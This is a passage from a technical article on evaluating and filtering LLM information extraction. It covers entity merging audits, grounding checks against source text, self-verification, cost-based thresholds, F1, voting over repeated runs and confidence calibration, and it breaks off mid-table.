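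Better results in a later task do not prove the merges were correct either. Zheng and colleagues tested merging in systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph. They set the program to remove 40% of entities, however many duplicates there were, and also filtered out unreliable triples. A language model compared answers from the original and cleaned graphs, and overall it chose those from the cleaned graph in 50% to 58% of comparisons.

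On two of the four collections, removing up to 70% of entities did no harm. Zheng and colleagues say that at this level the program also merges entities that are only marginally similar. The judge rated qualities such as comprehensiveness and diversity, so a broad answer could score well even if the graph had merged two distinct but related things. Random merging did worse than the full method, so the test can detect very bad merging, but not all over-merging.

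Poor results can be equally misleading. Choi and colleagues measured how many facts from an article they could recover from the knowledge graph built from it. With GPT-4o, KGGen kept 66.4% of the facts, while direct extraction of triples kept 78.1%. They argue that organizing facts around entities too early loses information. Both methods used the same merging procedure, so the difference must come mainly from extraction.

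### Audited merge accuracy

The best evidence on merge accuracy comes from Hu and colleagues, who checked 100 decisions of each of four kinds by hand:

| Decision | Correct | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Merge different labels | 91 | The system merged GSettings, a programming interface, with dconf, which stores its data |
| Merge identical labels | 98 | It merged two women called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived a century apart |
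| Keep identical labels apart | 100 | None found |
| Keep different labels apart | 95 | It kept two names for Plaza Etiopía in Mexico City |

Merging different labels, the step that removes synonym duplicates, was the least accurate. It was correct in 91 of the 100 triples sampled. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. Sampling triples also made common aliases more likely to be selected than rare ones. If rare aliases are harder to merge, the share of correct aliases is lower than 91%.

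The 95% figure may be too high. For each of 100 entities, the annotator looked for duplicates among the 20 entities with the most similar labels. This search could miss a duplicate with a very different name, such as "myocardial infarction" for "heart attack". Even if the figure is accurate, 5% of the 1.59 million entities, or about 80,000, have a duplicate.

Hu and colleagues also built a smaller graph without the second round. In this version, the system wrongly merged 5 of 100 new entities. In another 100 cases, it correctly merged a name into an existing entity, but in 22 the graph also contained a duplicate of that entity. They compare this 22% with the 5% of entities that had duplicates in the full system. The second round probably helps, but the two samples are not equivalent. The 5% comes from randomly chosen entities, while the 22% comes from merges, which tend to involve frequently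 mentioned entities that have had more chances to acquire duplicates.

A developer can use the same four-part audit on any merged list. The developer needs to check the merges to find different things that now share one entry, and the final list to find duplicates that remain.

### Near-synonyms and broader terms

Many pairs of names are closely related but differ in meaning. When merging entity types, Chepurova and colleagues don't let the model merge two labels if one is a kind of the other, which rules out one group of these pairs. The model can merge "movie" and "film" into one type, but "documentary film" stays separate from "film" because a documentary is a kind of film.

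Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for two names to be synonyms. Type 1 diabetes is not a kind of type 2 diabetes, and GSettings is not a kind of dconf, so both pairs pass. A stricter test would require everything the first name describes to fit the second, and vice versa.

Merging a broader term with a narrower one causes errors whichever name the system keeps. Suppose one patient's note mentions a heart attack and another's mentions only cardiovascular disease. If the system merges the terms under "cardiovascular disease", the first patient's record loses detail. If it uses "heart attack", the second patient's record contains a diagnosis that the note doesn't support. The extractor may have read both notes correctly, with the error arising only when the system merges the terms.

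A system can arrange such terms in a hierarchy instead of merging them. The atlas first groups names that mean the same thing into one entity, then sorts the entities into broader and narrower categories. It keeps "undergraduate student" and "higher-education student" as separate entities in one category, so a reader can search the whole category or only one of the two groups.

The right level of detail also depends on the purpose. Chepurova and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare their system's types with those in existing reference schemas. On one of two datasets, 54% to 59% were exact matches, and most of the others were broader or narrower than the reference type. Some of these broader or narrower types may be reasonable, so counting them all as errors would be too strict.

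### Linking variants without merging them

A system can also keep both names and link them as synonyms. Zheng and colleagues compared merging the entities, only linking them, and merging their information while keeping the linked names. Merging often gave better answers than linking alone. With links alone, a search needs an extra step to get from one name to the facts stored under the other.

This comparison measured answer quality, not the harm from a wrong merge, which can be hard to undo. When Zheng and colleagues' program merges two entities, it also deletes any relation between them, because the relation would connect the merged entity to itself. If it merged GSettings with dconf, it would delete the fact that GSettings stores its data in dconf. A wrong synonym link is much easier to remove because the original entities and their relations remain.

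Reversing a wrong merge requires knowing which facts the system found under each name, which a list of aliases may not record. GPTKB 2.0 stores both the entity's identifier and the original label in every triple. If "GSettings" was wrongly merged into dconf, a developer can select the triples with the label "GSettings" and move them to a new entity.

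## Checking each item against the source text

A grounding check tests whether the source text supports a returned item, so that a program can delete or flag items that fail. The simplest check searches the text for the item's name. Another has the model quote its evidence, then searches the text for that quote. A verifier, usually another model, can judge whether the quote entails the item, meaning that the item must be true if the quote is. A model can also reread the document and answer a question about each item. Searching for a name or quote only compares characters, so it takes little compute and always gives the same result, while judging meaning requires a model, which can be wrong.

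Suppose the clinical note reads: "Heart attack in 2021. T2DM, HTN, asthma and gout. Mother had breast cancer." HTN stands for hypertension. The model returns the same nine strings as before, each with a quote, but the quote for "high cholesterol" is invented. If every check works as intended, the results are:

| Returned string | Name occurs | Quote occurs | Quote entails item | Model confirms item |
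|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart attack | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| type 2 diabetes | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| T2DM | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| hypertension | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| high blood pressure | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| asthma | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| cardiovascular disease | Removed | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| high cholesterol | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
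| breast cancer | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| F1 after merging duplicates | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The name search removes "high cholesterol" but keeps the mother's breast cancer. It also removes "hypertension", which is correct but appears in the note as "HTN". Precision rises from 57% to 75%, recall falls from 80% to 60%, and F1 stays at 0.67.

The quote search keeps "hypertension" because its quote, "HTN", is in the note. But it would also have kept "high cholesterol" if the model had quoted "T2DM" as evidence. An entailment check would reject that item because diabetes does not entail high cholesterol. The check also removes "breast cancer", provided the verifier receives the full claim, "the patient has breast cancer", and a quote that includes the word "Mother". It keeps "cardiovascular disease" because a heart attack entails it. The last column shows the result if the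 verifier is also asked whether the term is as specific as the note allows.

None of the four checks looks for duplicates or can restore the missing gout.

### Searching for the name

A name search can reject far more correct items than invented ones. Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, extracted triples from the annual reports of two companies, Volvo and Elekta. They split the text into chunks of five sentences and searched each chunk for the exact subject and object of every triple. When a search failed, a language model reread the chunk and decided whether the text mentioned the entity in another form. These are the shares that failed for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Volvo report:

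| Check | Subjects not found | Objects not found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 65.2% | 22.5% |
| Exact search, then a model rechecks failures | 1.6% | 0.24% |

Wesslund and colleagues explain that the extractor often replaced a pronoun or an unstated subject with a name. If a chunk reads "It increased its sales", a useful triple has to name the company, but an exact search doesn't find that name in the chunk and counts it as a hallucination. Objects are more often amounts or dates, which the model can copy. Searching only the chunk probably added to the failures, because the company's name may be in a heading just before it. Searching the whole report would find the name but prove little, since a company's name occurs throughout its annual report.

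The 1.6% rate may be too low. The second model reversed about 98% of the failed subject searches, and the researchers checked only ten of its decisions by hand. All ten were correct, but if 10% of all the reversals were wrong, the true rate would be about 8%. The second model also received only the failed searches, so an entity that occurs in the chunk passes even when the triple connects it to the wrong amount.

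For keyphrase extraction, *MAPEX* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes redundant phrases, standardizes abbreviations, and then deletes phrases that do not occur in the document. Together, the three steps raised the average F1 for five keyphrases from 20.5% to 22.2% for the version designed for long documents, and from 20.3% to 21.9% for the other. The effect of the deletion alone is unknown. The order of the steps could also cause errors, because standardizing "T2DM" to "type 2 diabetes" might produce a phrase that isn't in the document, and a correct keyphrase would then be deleted.

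Name searches work better when the program knows how a name can vary. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had the model DeepSeek V3 list the laws and court decisions that Italian tax judgments cite. A program keeps a citation if any of these steps finds it in the judgment:

1. Search for the citation after removing capitals, spaces and punctuation.
2. Convert the citation to a standard identifier and compare it with the identifiers of all citations in the judgment.
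3. Search for the number of the law or decision, then for its year within 100 characters of that number.

General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or year. The program accepts one only if it appears both in the text and on a list of 182 principles compiled by experts.

Two tax-law experts checked 264 citations from 50 judgments and classed 31 as hallucinated. The program removed 29 of them along with 7 of the 233 valid citations, which lowered the hallucinated share from 11.7% to 0.9%. The two it missed named the wrong court, but the number and year in each matched figures in the judgment. Twelve of the 31 were concepts that appeared in the judgment but were not legal principles, and the program would have kept them without the list of principles.

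The check does not test relevance. After it, the experts still considered 26% to 28% of the citations irrelevant to the legal issue the model had listed them under. Most of these were real citations from the judgment.

### Searching for a quote

Asking for a quote lets the model use a different name from the document without failing the check. Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), in *BatteryLake*, use quotes to collect descriptions of battery experiments from web pages and papers. For a value v with quote e from source E, their rule is

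if v is not null, then e must occur in E and e must entail v

A program checks only the quotes, rejecting any value whose quote is not in the source. The instructions also forbid the model to guess from general knowledge, such as by inferring a battery's chemistry from a dataset's name. People review values with low confidence scores. Zhu and colleagues say that the quote check turns most hallucinations into detectable failures, but they report no accuracy figures for it.

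Models seem to quote ordinary text fairly reliably. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's quotes with the text of the source papers and accepted a quote if it was at least 80% similar to a passage. Overall, 7.7% of quotes failed, but excluding quotes that described tables and figures lowered the failure rate to 1.4%. Tables and figures often change when a program converts a PDF to text, so many of the failed quotes about them may be conversion errors rather than inventions.

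In *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction*, Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate. They extracted 53 fields from each of 24,588 abstracts about patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer. The system failed to process 0.5% of the abstract-field pairs, and in 60.9% of those failures the quote was not in the abstract. Because most fields were blank, the rate should be calculated only over fields that had a value, which were about 21% of the fields in a sample. This suggests that roughly 1.4% of values had a quote that was not in the abstract.

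Even rare failures affect many records when each record has many fields. In the sarcoma study, 20.8% of abstracts had at least one field that the system could not process. A developer who discarded every record with a failed quote would lose about a fifth of the collection.

A real quote can also accompany a wrong value. People checked the 1,115 values the system had returned for 100 sarcoma abstracts. All had passed the quote search, but 56 were wrong, including 34 in fields that should have been blank. Reichenpfader and colleagues explain that a quote may describe a different tumour or background information, or give a duration measured from the wrong starting point. The system correctly identified where the cancer had spread in only 18 of 24 cases.

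Short quotes are easier to copy exactly, but they can lose context. For example, "breast cancer" looks like evidence about the patient when quoted from "Mother had breast cancer". *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) instructs models to copy the shortest spans that support a claim, character for character. It also requires each span to make sense on its own, which partly guards against lost context.

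### Low evidence hit rates in threat reports

In his study of threat reports, Qian also measured an evidence hit rate, which is how often the segment of text behind an extracted item contained the evidence that the model claimed. Averages ranged from 0.19 to 0.51, depending on the model, the set of reports and how similar the wording had to be. With the strictest threshold, the rates on the test reports were:

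| Model | Evidence hit rate |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.235 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.371 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.396 |

These rates look inconsistent with the finding that the same models rarely invented entities. Qian attributes most of the misses to standard names. For example, a model returns the attack technique "Spearphishing Link" where the report's wording is "malicious hyperlink in the email attachment". The report contains evidence of the technique but not the returned name. This explains the misses for attack techniques better than those for vulnerabilities, which reports usually identify by a standard code that the model can copy.

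Software errors can also lower the hit rate. An early version of the measurement treated every line break in a PDF as the end of a sentence, so it missed evidence that continued onto the next line. Correcting this raised the hit rate on 30 reports from 0.046 to 0.220. The remaining low rates are therefore weak evidence that the models invented their quotes, but they show that a strict search would reject many correct items in these reports. These rates are not directly comparable with the climate and sarcoma figures, which measure only whether a quote occurs in the source.

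### Testing whether the quote supports the item

An entailment check can reject a real but irrelevant quote. Achkar, Gollub and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews*, applied one to 72,678 reviews of research literature. They wanted to record how each review had searched for studies and which ones it had included. Their procedure works as follows:

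1. The model Qwen3-32B extracts each value with a quote.
2. A program searches for the quote and tolerates small differences, because the text comes from scanned pages.
3. MiniCheck, a model trained for fact-checking, judges whether the quote supports the value.
4. If either check fails, the program replaces the value with null.
5. Qwen3-32B tries again to fill the null fields, and the new answers go through the same checks.

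The researchers compared 60 of the resulting records with the original papers: 20 with most fields filled, 20 with some filled and 20 with most fields null. The mostly filled records were generally accurate. In the partly filled ones, the model had often found the right information, but the checks had deleted it. The deleted values included the rules for selecting studies and the number of studies the search had found.

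These values typically depended on several sentences or needed rewording. Suppose a review says on one page that it includes only adults and on the next that it excludes studies published before 2000. "Adults, studies from 2000 onwards" is a correct summary, but neither sentence entails all of it. If the model joins the two sentences into one quote, a search for that quote may fail because the sentences are not next to each other in the paper.

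Achkar and colleagues do not report how many correct values the checks deleted, and they do not separate the deletions by MiniCheck from those by the quote search. Most of the nearly empty records were correct, because the documents were corrections, supplements or registrations that did not describe a review's methods. A high share of nulls therefore does not prove that a verifier is too strict.

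A developer could reduce this loss by allowing several quotes per item and giving them to the verifier together. The developer could also split the item, so that the verifier checks "adults" against one sentence and "from 2000 onwards" against the other. Neither change helps with terms that are too general.

### Asking a model to confirm each item

In self-verification, the model that extracted an item also decides whether to keep it. *GPT-NER* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple version for named entity recognition. In one example, GPT-3 marks "Hendrix" as a location in the headline "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17". A second prompt asks whether the word is a location in that sentence, and a program removes the label if the answer is "no".

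With the best method of choosing examples for the prompt, self-verification raised F1 only slightly, from 89.97% to 90.91% on one standard collection of news articles and from 81.73% to 82.20% on OntoNotes, a more varied collection. Recall on the news articles also rose, from 91.40% to 92.06%, although deleting items can't normally raise recall. This may be because the system labelled each entity type separately, so removing a wrong label from a word could have made room for the right one. The hydropower study had a similar anomaly.

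Neupane, Chapagain and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Named Entity Recognition in Low-Resource Language Nepali*, tried the same method with GPT-4o on 100 examples from Nepali news:

| Entity type | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Organization | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Location | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
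| Event | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Date | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

For people, GPT-4o removed most of the wrong names without losing correct ones. For dates, the figures imply that it rejected about 76% of the wrong items but also 68% of the correct ones. It was asked only whether the word was a "Date entity", with no definition, so it may have used a narrower idea of a date than the annotators did. Overall F1 still rose from 0.63 to 0.69, so the overall score alone would not reveal the problem with dates.

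*Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* included a definition of the entity type in each verification question. On 214 difficult tweets, recall fell only from 71.71% to 70.17%, and F1 changed by 0.03 percentage points. Based on the published scores, the model, Gemma 4 26B, appears to have removed about a dozen wrong names and six correct ones. The definition may have prevented a loss like the one for dates, but the studies used different models and texts, so comparing them can't isolate the definition's effect.

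The share of deleted items that were really wrong is a useful way to compare verifiers. It was about 67% for the tweets and 78% for the Nepali news, compared with 89% in the malware study, where the verifier also had evidence from a separate search. These percentages come from small samples, and two are estimates from rounded scores. A developer can measure the share directly by saving every deleted item and checking a sample.

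### Why a verifier can repeat the extractor's mistakes

If a model wrongly extracts "high cholesterol" because it often occurs with diabetes and heart attacks, the same association can lead the model to confirm the item when checking it. The wrong items that reach the verifier are also a biased sample, because the extractor has already accepted all of them. A model that rejects 90% of randomly chosen wrong diseases may therefore reject a much smaller share of its own errors.

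Qian measured this on the groups that models had extracted from threat reports, many of which were only background mentions. Each model judged whether the groups it had returned were related to the attack:

| Model | Correct groups accepted | Wrong but mentioned groups accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.1% | 50.1% |

Deleting the items that DeepSeek rejected would be almost the same as deleting items at random. GLM's answers were much more useful, since deleting the groups it rejected would remove about half of the wrong groups and 13% of the correct ones. Self-verification can therefore work, but a developer has to test it on the errors that the extractor makes. Qian recommends using a verifier only after checking that it can reject background mentions.

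Using a different model as the verifier may help because it was trained differently. But both models can misread the same ambiguous sentence, and neither has a definition that the prompt leaves out. Qian also tested a separate commercial verifier and found that its usefulness depended on whether its judgements of short passages matched the gold list's standard for the whole report. Voting over repeated runs is similarly limited because every run can make the same mistake.

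Grounding checks cannot detect errors in the document itself. When Qian inserted a false sentence that blamed the attack on another organization, DeepSeek accepted it in 73.3% of tests and GLM in 95.6%. The extracted claim would pass both a text search and an entailment check, because the sentence is in the report and entails the claim. If the task is to extract what the report states, accepting the sentence may even be correct.

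The choice of check also depends on which errors are common. Wesslund and colleagues save money by searching the source text for each item and sending a model only the items that the search doesn't find. This suits a task where most of those items are just harmless changes of name. In threat reports, nearly all wrong items occur in the text, so this method would miss most of the errors. The developer should instead send the items that pass the search to a relevance check.

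### Extractors that can only copy

Some extractors make the search unnecessary because they return only text from the document. The taggers described at the start do this by labelling words. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) uses the approach to answer questions about research papers. Its system finds relevant passages and marks the words that answer the question, so the user reads the papers' own sentences.

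The researchers compared several ways of choosing the words. A classifier with 150 million parameters, very small by current standards, reached a word-level F1 of 53.6%, while the best language model reached 48.7%. The researchers trained the classifier on labels from their own software, and people labelled the test data. The method invents no text, so the term "hallucination-free" in the paper's title is accurate in that narrow sense, but an F1 of 53.6% means that the selected words often differed from those the annotators chose.

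A decoder can also restrict a language model to copying items word for word from the document. As the model writes an item, the decoder tracks every place in the document where the words so far occur. It permits only the tokens that come next in those places, or the end of the item. In the clinical note, after "breast", the model can only write "cancer" or end the item. It can't begin "high cholesterol" because the word "high" is not in the note.

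If the decoder only lets the model copy from the source text, the model may just replace a blocked word with a wrong phrase from the text, much as it may fill in a wrong value when a schema forbids null. The decoder should therefore always let the model end the list. The copying rule also prevents the model from writing "hypertension" where the source has "HTN", so a later program has to expand the abbreviation. The rule can't be used for fields that ask for codes, summaries or keyphrases that don't appear in the text.

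Wang and colleagues use a looser form of copying, in which GPT-3 rewrites the whole sentence and puts markers around each entity. On 100 sentences, this gave an F1 of 92.7%, compared with 38.7% when the model listed each entity with its position and 29.8% when it wrote a label for every word. GPT-3 often miscounted the words or confused word positions with character positions.

A model asked to copy a sentence and put markers around its entities may copy the sentence incorrectly. When Neupane and colleagues tried this format in Nepali, Llama 3 8B returned only a fragment of one sentence, and Mistral Large wrote an explanation in English. A program can detect such failures by removing the markers and comparing the result with the original sentence. If the two match exactly, every marked entity comes from the text, although the model may still have marked the wrong words.

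## Choosing between missed items and false ones

Most checks and filters delete some correct items along with the false ones. Whether one is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A doctor who reads a false entry for "high cholesterol" in a summary can check the chart and dismiss it, but a missing penicillin allergy could kill the patient. In a database that nobody checks, a false entry may do more damage than a missing one.

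### The break-even probability

Suppose an item has probability p of being correct, a false item costs c_FP and a missed one costs c_FN. Keeping the item costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, because it does harm only if it is false. Dropping it costs p × c_FN on average. Keeping it is cheaper if

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss and a false item are equally bad, the threshold for including an item is a 0.5 probability that it is correct. If a miss is four times as bad as a false item, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the list should include many items that are probably wrong. If a false item is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8.

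The threshold depends only on how bad a missed item is relative to a false one, so a developer doesn't need to put a monetary value on either. The developer can just ask users how many false items they would accept to gain one correct one. If they say four, the threshold is 0.2.

The rule treats each item separately, so it doesn't account for duplicates or list length. A second name for a condition already in the list adds nothing, even if p is 1, and people stop reading a list that is too long. The rule also needs a trustworthy value of p, which is hard to get from a language model.

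### What maximizing F1 implies

Many developers skip the costs and choose whichever settings give the highest F1. This also sets a threshold, though a different one. In terms of counts, the F measure with weight β is

F = (1 + β²) × correct items returned ÷ (all items returned + β² × gold items)

Adding an item with probability p raises the top of the fraction by (1 + β²) × p on average and the bottom by 1. The fraction grows if (1 + β²) × p is larger than F itself, so the item is worth keeping if

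p > F ÷ (1 + β²)

For F1, β is 1 and the threshold is F1/2. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that the best possible rule keeps an item exactly when its probability is at least half of the F1 that the rule achieves. The threshold therefore depends on how well the system does, and the costs play no part in it. Setting it equal to the break-even probability gives the cost ratio that a developer accepts by maximizing F1:

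| Best achievable F1 | Threshold | Implied cost of a miss, if a false item costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 9 |

The threshold can never exceed 0.5, so a false item never counts as worse than a miss under F1. F1 also favours longer lists from weaker extractors. If 100 candidates each have a 10% chance of being correct, returning all of them gives 10% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.18. The threshold is then half of that, 0.09, so every candidate passes.

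Changing β moves the threshold, but the threshold still depends on the best achievable score. If that score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.16 for a β of 2 and 0.64 for a β of 0.5. A threshold of 0.16 treats a miss as 5.25 times as bad as a false item, which few people would guess from "recall is twice as important". Other summary scores also imply thresholds. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives one for a measure proportional to precision times recall, showing that the measure is highest when the threshold is half the precision.

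*Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a cutoff can be tuned on any score that puts the items in the same order as their true probabilities would. The developer tries different cutoffs on documents with gold lists and keeps the best one. To minimize costs instead, the developer adds up the cost of all errors at each cutoff and keeps the cutoff with the lowest total.

### Combining repeated runs

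Such scores can come from sample agreement, the share of repeated runs on the same document that return the same item. A program can keep every item that any run returned (the union) or only those that enough runs returned (a vote).

Suppose a document has 10 true items, and a run returns each with probability 0.6. There are also 10 false items, and a run returns each with probability 0.2. If the runs are independent, the union of five runs includes a given true item with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or 0.99, and a given false one with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. Suppose also that one user loses 4 for each miss and 1 for each false item, and a second loses 1 for each miss and 4 for each false item. These are the expected results for each rule, with each user's total loss.

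| Rule | True items | False items | Precision | Recall | Cost, misses worse | Cost, false items worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 6.0 | 2.0 | 75% | 60% | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| At least 1 of 5 (union) | 9.9 | 6.7 | 60% | 99% | 7.1 | 27.0 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 78% | 91% | 6.1 | 11.4 |
| At least 3 of 5 (majority) | 6.8 | 0.6 | 92% | 68% | 13.3 | 5.5 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 98% | 34% | 26.6 | 6.9 |

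A majority vote has higher precision and recall than a single run, but it is a poor choice for the first user, who should require only two votes. In this example, an item has a 16% chance of being true if it appears in one of the five runs, 53% if it appears in two, and 87% if it appears in three. The first user's break-even threshold of 0.2 falls between one vote and two, and the second user's threshold of 0.8 falls between two and three. The union is the best rule only if a missed item is more than 5.3 times as harmful as a false one.

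### When every run makes the same mistake

These figures hold only if each false item appears in few runs. A false item that the model returns in 90% of runs passes a majority vote of five runs 99% of the time. A model that attributes the mother's breast cancer to the patient will probably do so again when it processes the same sentence again.

When the same errors recur across runs, a majority vote removes fewer false items and the union adds fewer. If two of the ten false items appeared in 90% of runs and the other eight in only 2.5%, a single run would still return two false items on average, so a developer who looked at one run would notice no difference. But a majority vote would leave 2.0 false items instead of 0.6, and the union would have 3.0 instead of 6.7.

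Experiments outside extraction have found this kind of failure. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), taking a majority vote over 64 answers from small models, instead of a single answer, lowered expected accuracy on most of the hard science problems. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote. Neither agreement among a few samples nor token uncertainty predicted where voting would lower accuracy.

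*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested models on tasks with many steps, where an early mistake tends to ruin the rest of the run. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. The equivalent for a list is to keep only the items that appear in every run, which suits users for whom a false item is much worse than a missed one.

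Voting can also delete a correct item because it has several names. If two runs return "T2DM", two return "type 2 diabetes" and one returns "adult-onset diabetes", all five have found the condition, but no name has a majority. *Noise or Nuance* measured the effect with a small model that completed facts from memory, keeping only answers that appeared at least twice:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
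|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.101 | 0.310 |
| Program counts identical strings | 0.098 | 0.290 |
| Language model groups equivalent answers | 0.147 | 0.341 |

Counting identical strings didn't improve precision. Merging names before the vote avoids the problem, although a wrong merge would combine the votes for two different things.

### Strict and permissive prompts

The wording of the prompt can also shift the balance between missed and false items. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes three prompts for extracting entities and relations from papers on crops such as millet and buckwheat. The strict prompt lists the usual entity types for each relation, such as a variety that has a trait. The relaxed prompt allows any combination that fits the relation's definition and tells the model to favour recall.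 The balanced prompt lists common patterns but adds that others are possible.

The prompts were tested on 100 documents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The task's score is half F1, a quarter precision and a quarter recall, and relations count for 60% of the total.

| Method | Entities | Relations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | 0.710 | 0.238 | 0.427 |
| Relaxed prompt | 0.686 | 0.186 | 0.386 |
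| Balanced prompt | 0.698 | 0.193 | 0.395 |
| All three, merged | 0.718 | 0.251 | 0.438 |
| All three, with worked examples | 0.735 | 0.310 | 0.480 |
| The same, 60 runs per prompt, majority vote | 0.746 | 0.370 | 0.521 |

Zhao and Wang say that the strict prompt did best because of its precision on relations and that the relaxed one had slightly higher recall, but they publish only combined scores. A user who worries about missed items might still prefer the relaxed prompt for its reported recall. The strict prompt's advantage may also come partly from its list of typical pairs, which gives the model some information about the annotators' habits.

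The runs differed because each included eight examples drawn at random from the 30 most similar training documents. Varying the prompt this way is meant to keep the model from repeating the same errors, though it can't remove a misunderstanding that all versions share. The score rose from 0.481 with one run per prompt to 0.520 with 15. Beyond that, the score stayed level, and more runs mainly made the results more stable.

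A relation needed 91 of 180 votes to be accepted. Each prompt could supply at most 60, so a relation found only with the relaxed prompt could not pass. A threshold of 100 scored slightly higher, at 0.529, but that score was measured on the same 100 documents used to find the threshold. The method won its competition with a total score of 0.499 on the official test documents, just ahead of the second-placed team's 0.497.

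Instead of changing the rules, a developer can tell the model to play a strict or a lenient reader. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, did this to select lung cancer trials for a review from a collection of more than 2,200. They gave five copies of one model different roles, including a "strict regulator" told to prefer missing a trial to including a wrong one, and a "permissive clinician" told to include trials that seemed clinically right. The copies could revise their answers for up to three rounds. These are the F1 scores:

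| Model | One copy | Majority vote of five | People decide disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.736 | 0.859 | 0.955 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.874 |
| HopeAI Gemma4 | 0.839 | 0.844 | 0.869 |

DeepSeek on its own was too strict and found only 58% of the eligible trials, so the other roles had many mistakes to correct. Voting made almost no difference for the other two models, presumably because their copies agreed on most of their mistakes. Human reviewers never see a mistake on which all five copies agree. Using five copies also took four to five times as many tokens.

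Asking a model for a shorter list has mixed effects. *Zero-Shot Keyphrase Generation* told models to return only the most relevant keyphrases. For Llama-3 8B, this raised F1 on present keyphrases from 35.5% to 39.0% on SemEval, a collection of scientific papers, but lowered it from 48.3% to 45.1% on Inspec. Documents in Inspec have many gold keyphrases, so there were fewer surplus keyphrases to remove.

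### Keeping everything, or ordering it first

When missing an item is much worse than including a false one, the union, which keeps every item found in any run, is a strong choice. Shamay (2026), in *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 pick out important items from batches of one office worker's messages, five times per batch. The same model then merged the five lists, a step known as fusion. Recall was 0.073 lower with fusion than with the union, because the model tended to drop correct items that only one run had found. With a prompt to favour recall, the gap shrank to 0.002.

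A model that merges lists by choosing from them can match the union's recall but never exceed it, so the union was bound to do well in this test. Merging is meant to remove false items, but Shamay does not report precision for this experiment. The result supports using the union when only recall matters, but it can't show whether merging removed enough false items to justify the loss of recall.

*Zero-Shot Keyphrase Generation* combined ten runs in several ways. One was a union in no particular order, and another sorted the phrases by how many runs had returned them. In both cases, a program then cut the list to the average length of a single run's list. These are F1 scores for present keyphrases, as percentages:

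| Model | Collection | One run | Unordered union, cut | Sorted by frequency, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Inspec | 48.3 | 36.5 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | KPTimes (news) | 27.0 | 13.0 | 24.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Inspec | 48.2 | 33.8 | 54.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | KPTimes | 9.3 | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | Inspec | 56.8 | 46.0 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | KPTimes | 11.4 | 8.8 | 12.1 |

The union scored badly because the cut removed phrases without regard to quality, so these scores do not measure how well keeping every phrase works. They do show that agreement between samples is informative. Sorting by frequency gave the most consistent gains of the methods tested, although it made Llama-3 worse on news.

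### Stated confidence and sample agreement

A model can also state how confident it is in each item. The break-even rule requires this confidence to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the items with a stated confidence of 80% are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. It is calculated by grouping items by stated confidence, finding the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging these differences, weighted by group size. If a model states 90% for every item and 10% are correct, the error is 0.80.

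In the threat-report study, Qian found calibration errors of 0.53 to 0.94 for stated confidence. The models' average confidence was at least 80%, but only 5% to 32% of the items were correct. A program that kept items with a stated confidence above 0.2 would keep nearly all of them. The more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol was no better calibrated. For vulnerabilities, sample agreement over five runs had a much lower calibration error (0.16 to 0.21) than stated confidence (0.84 to 0.94).

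A badly calibrated score can still put items in a useful order. Qian sorted the items by different scores and measured how much higher precision was in the top 30% than overall. The third score is simply how often the report mentions the item. The gains are in percentage points:

| Model | Item type | Sample agreement | Stated confidence | Number of mentions |
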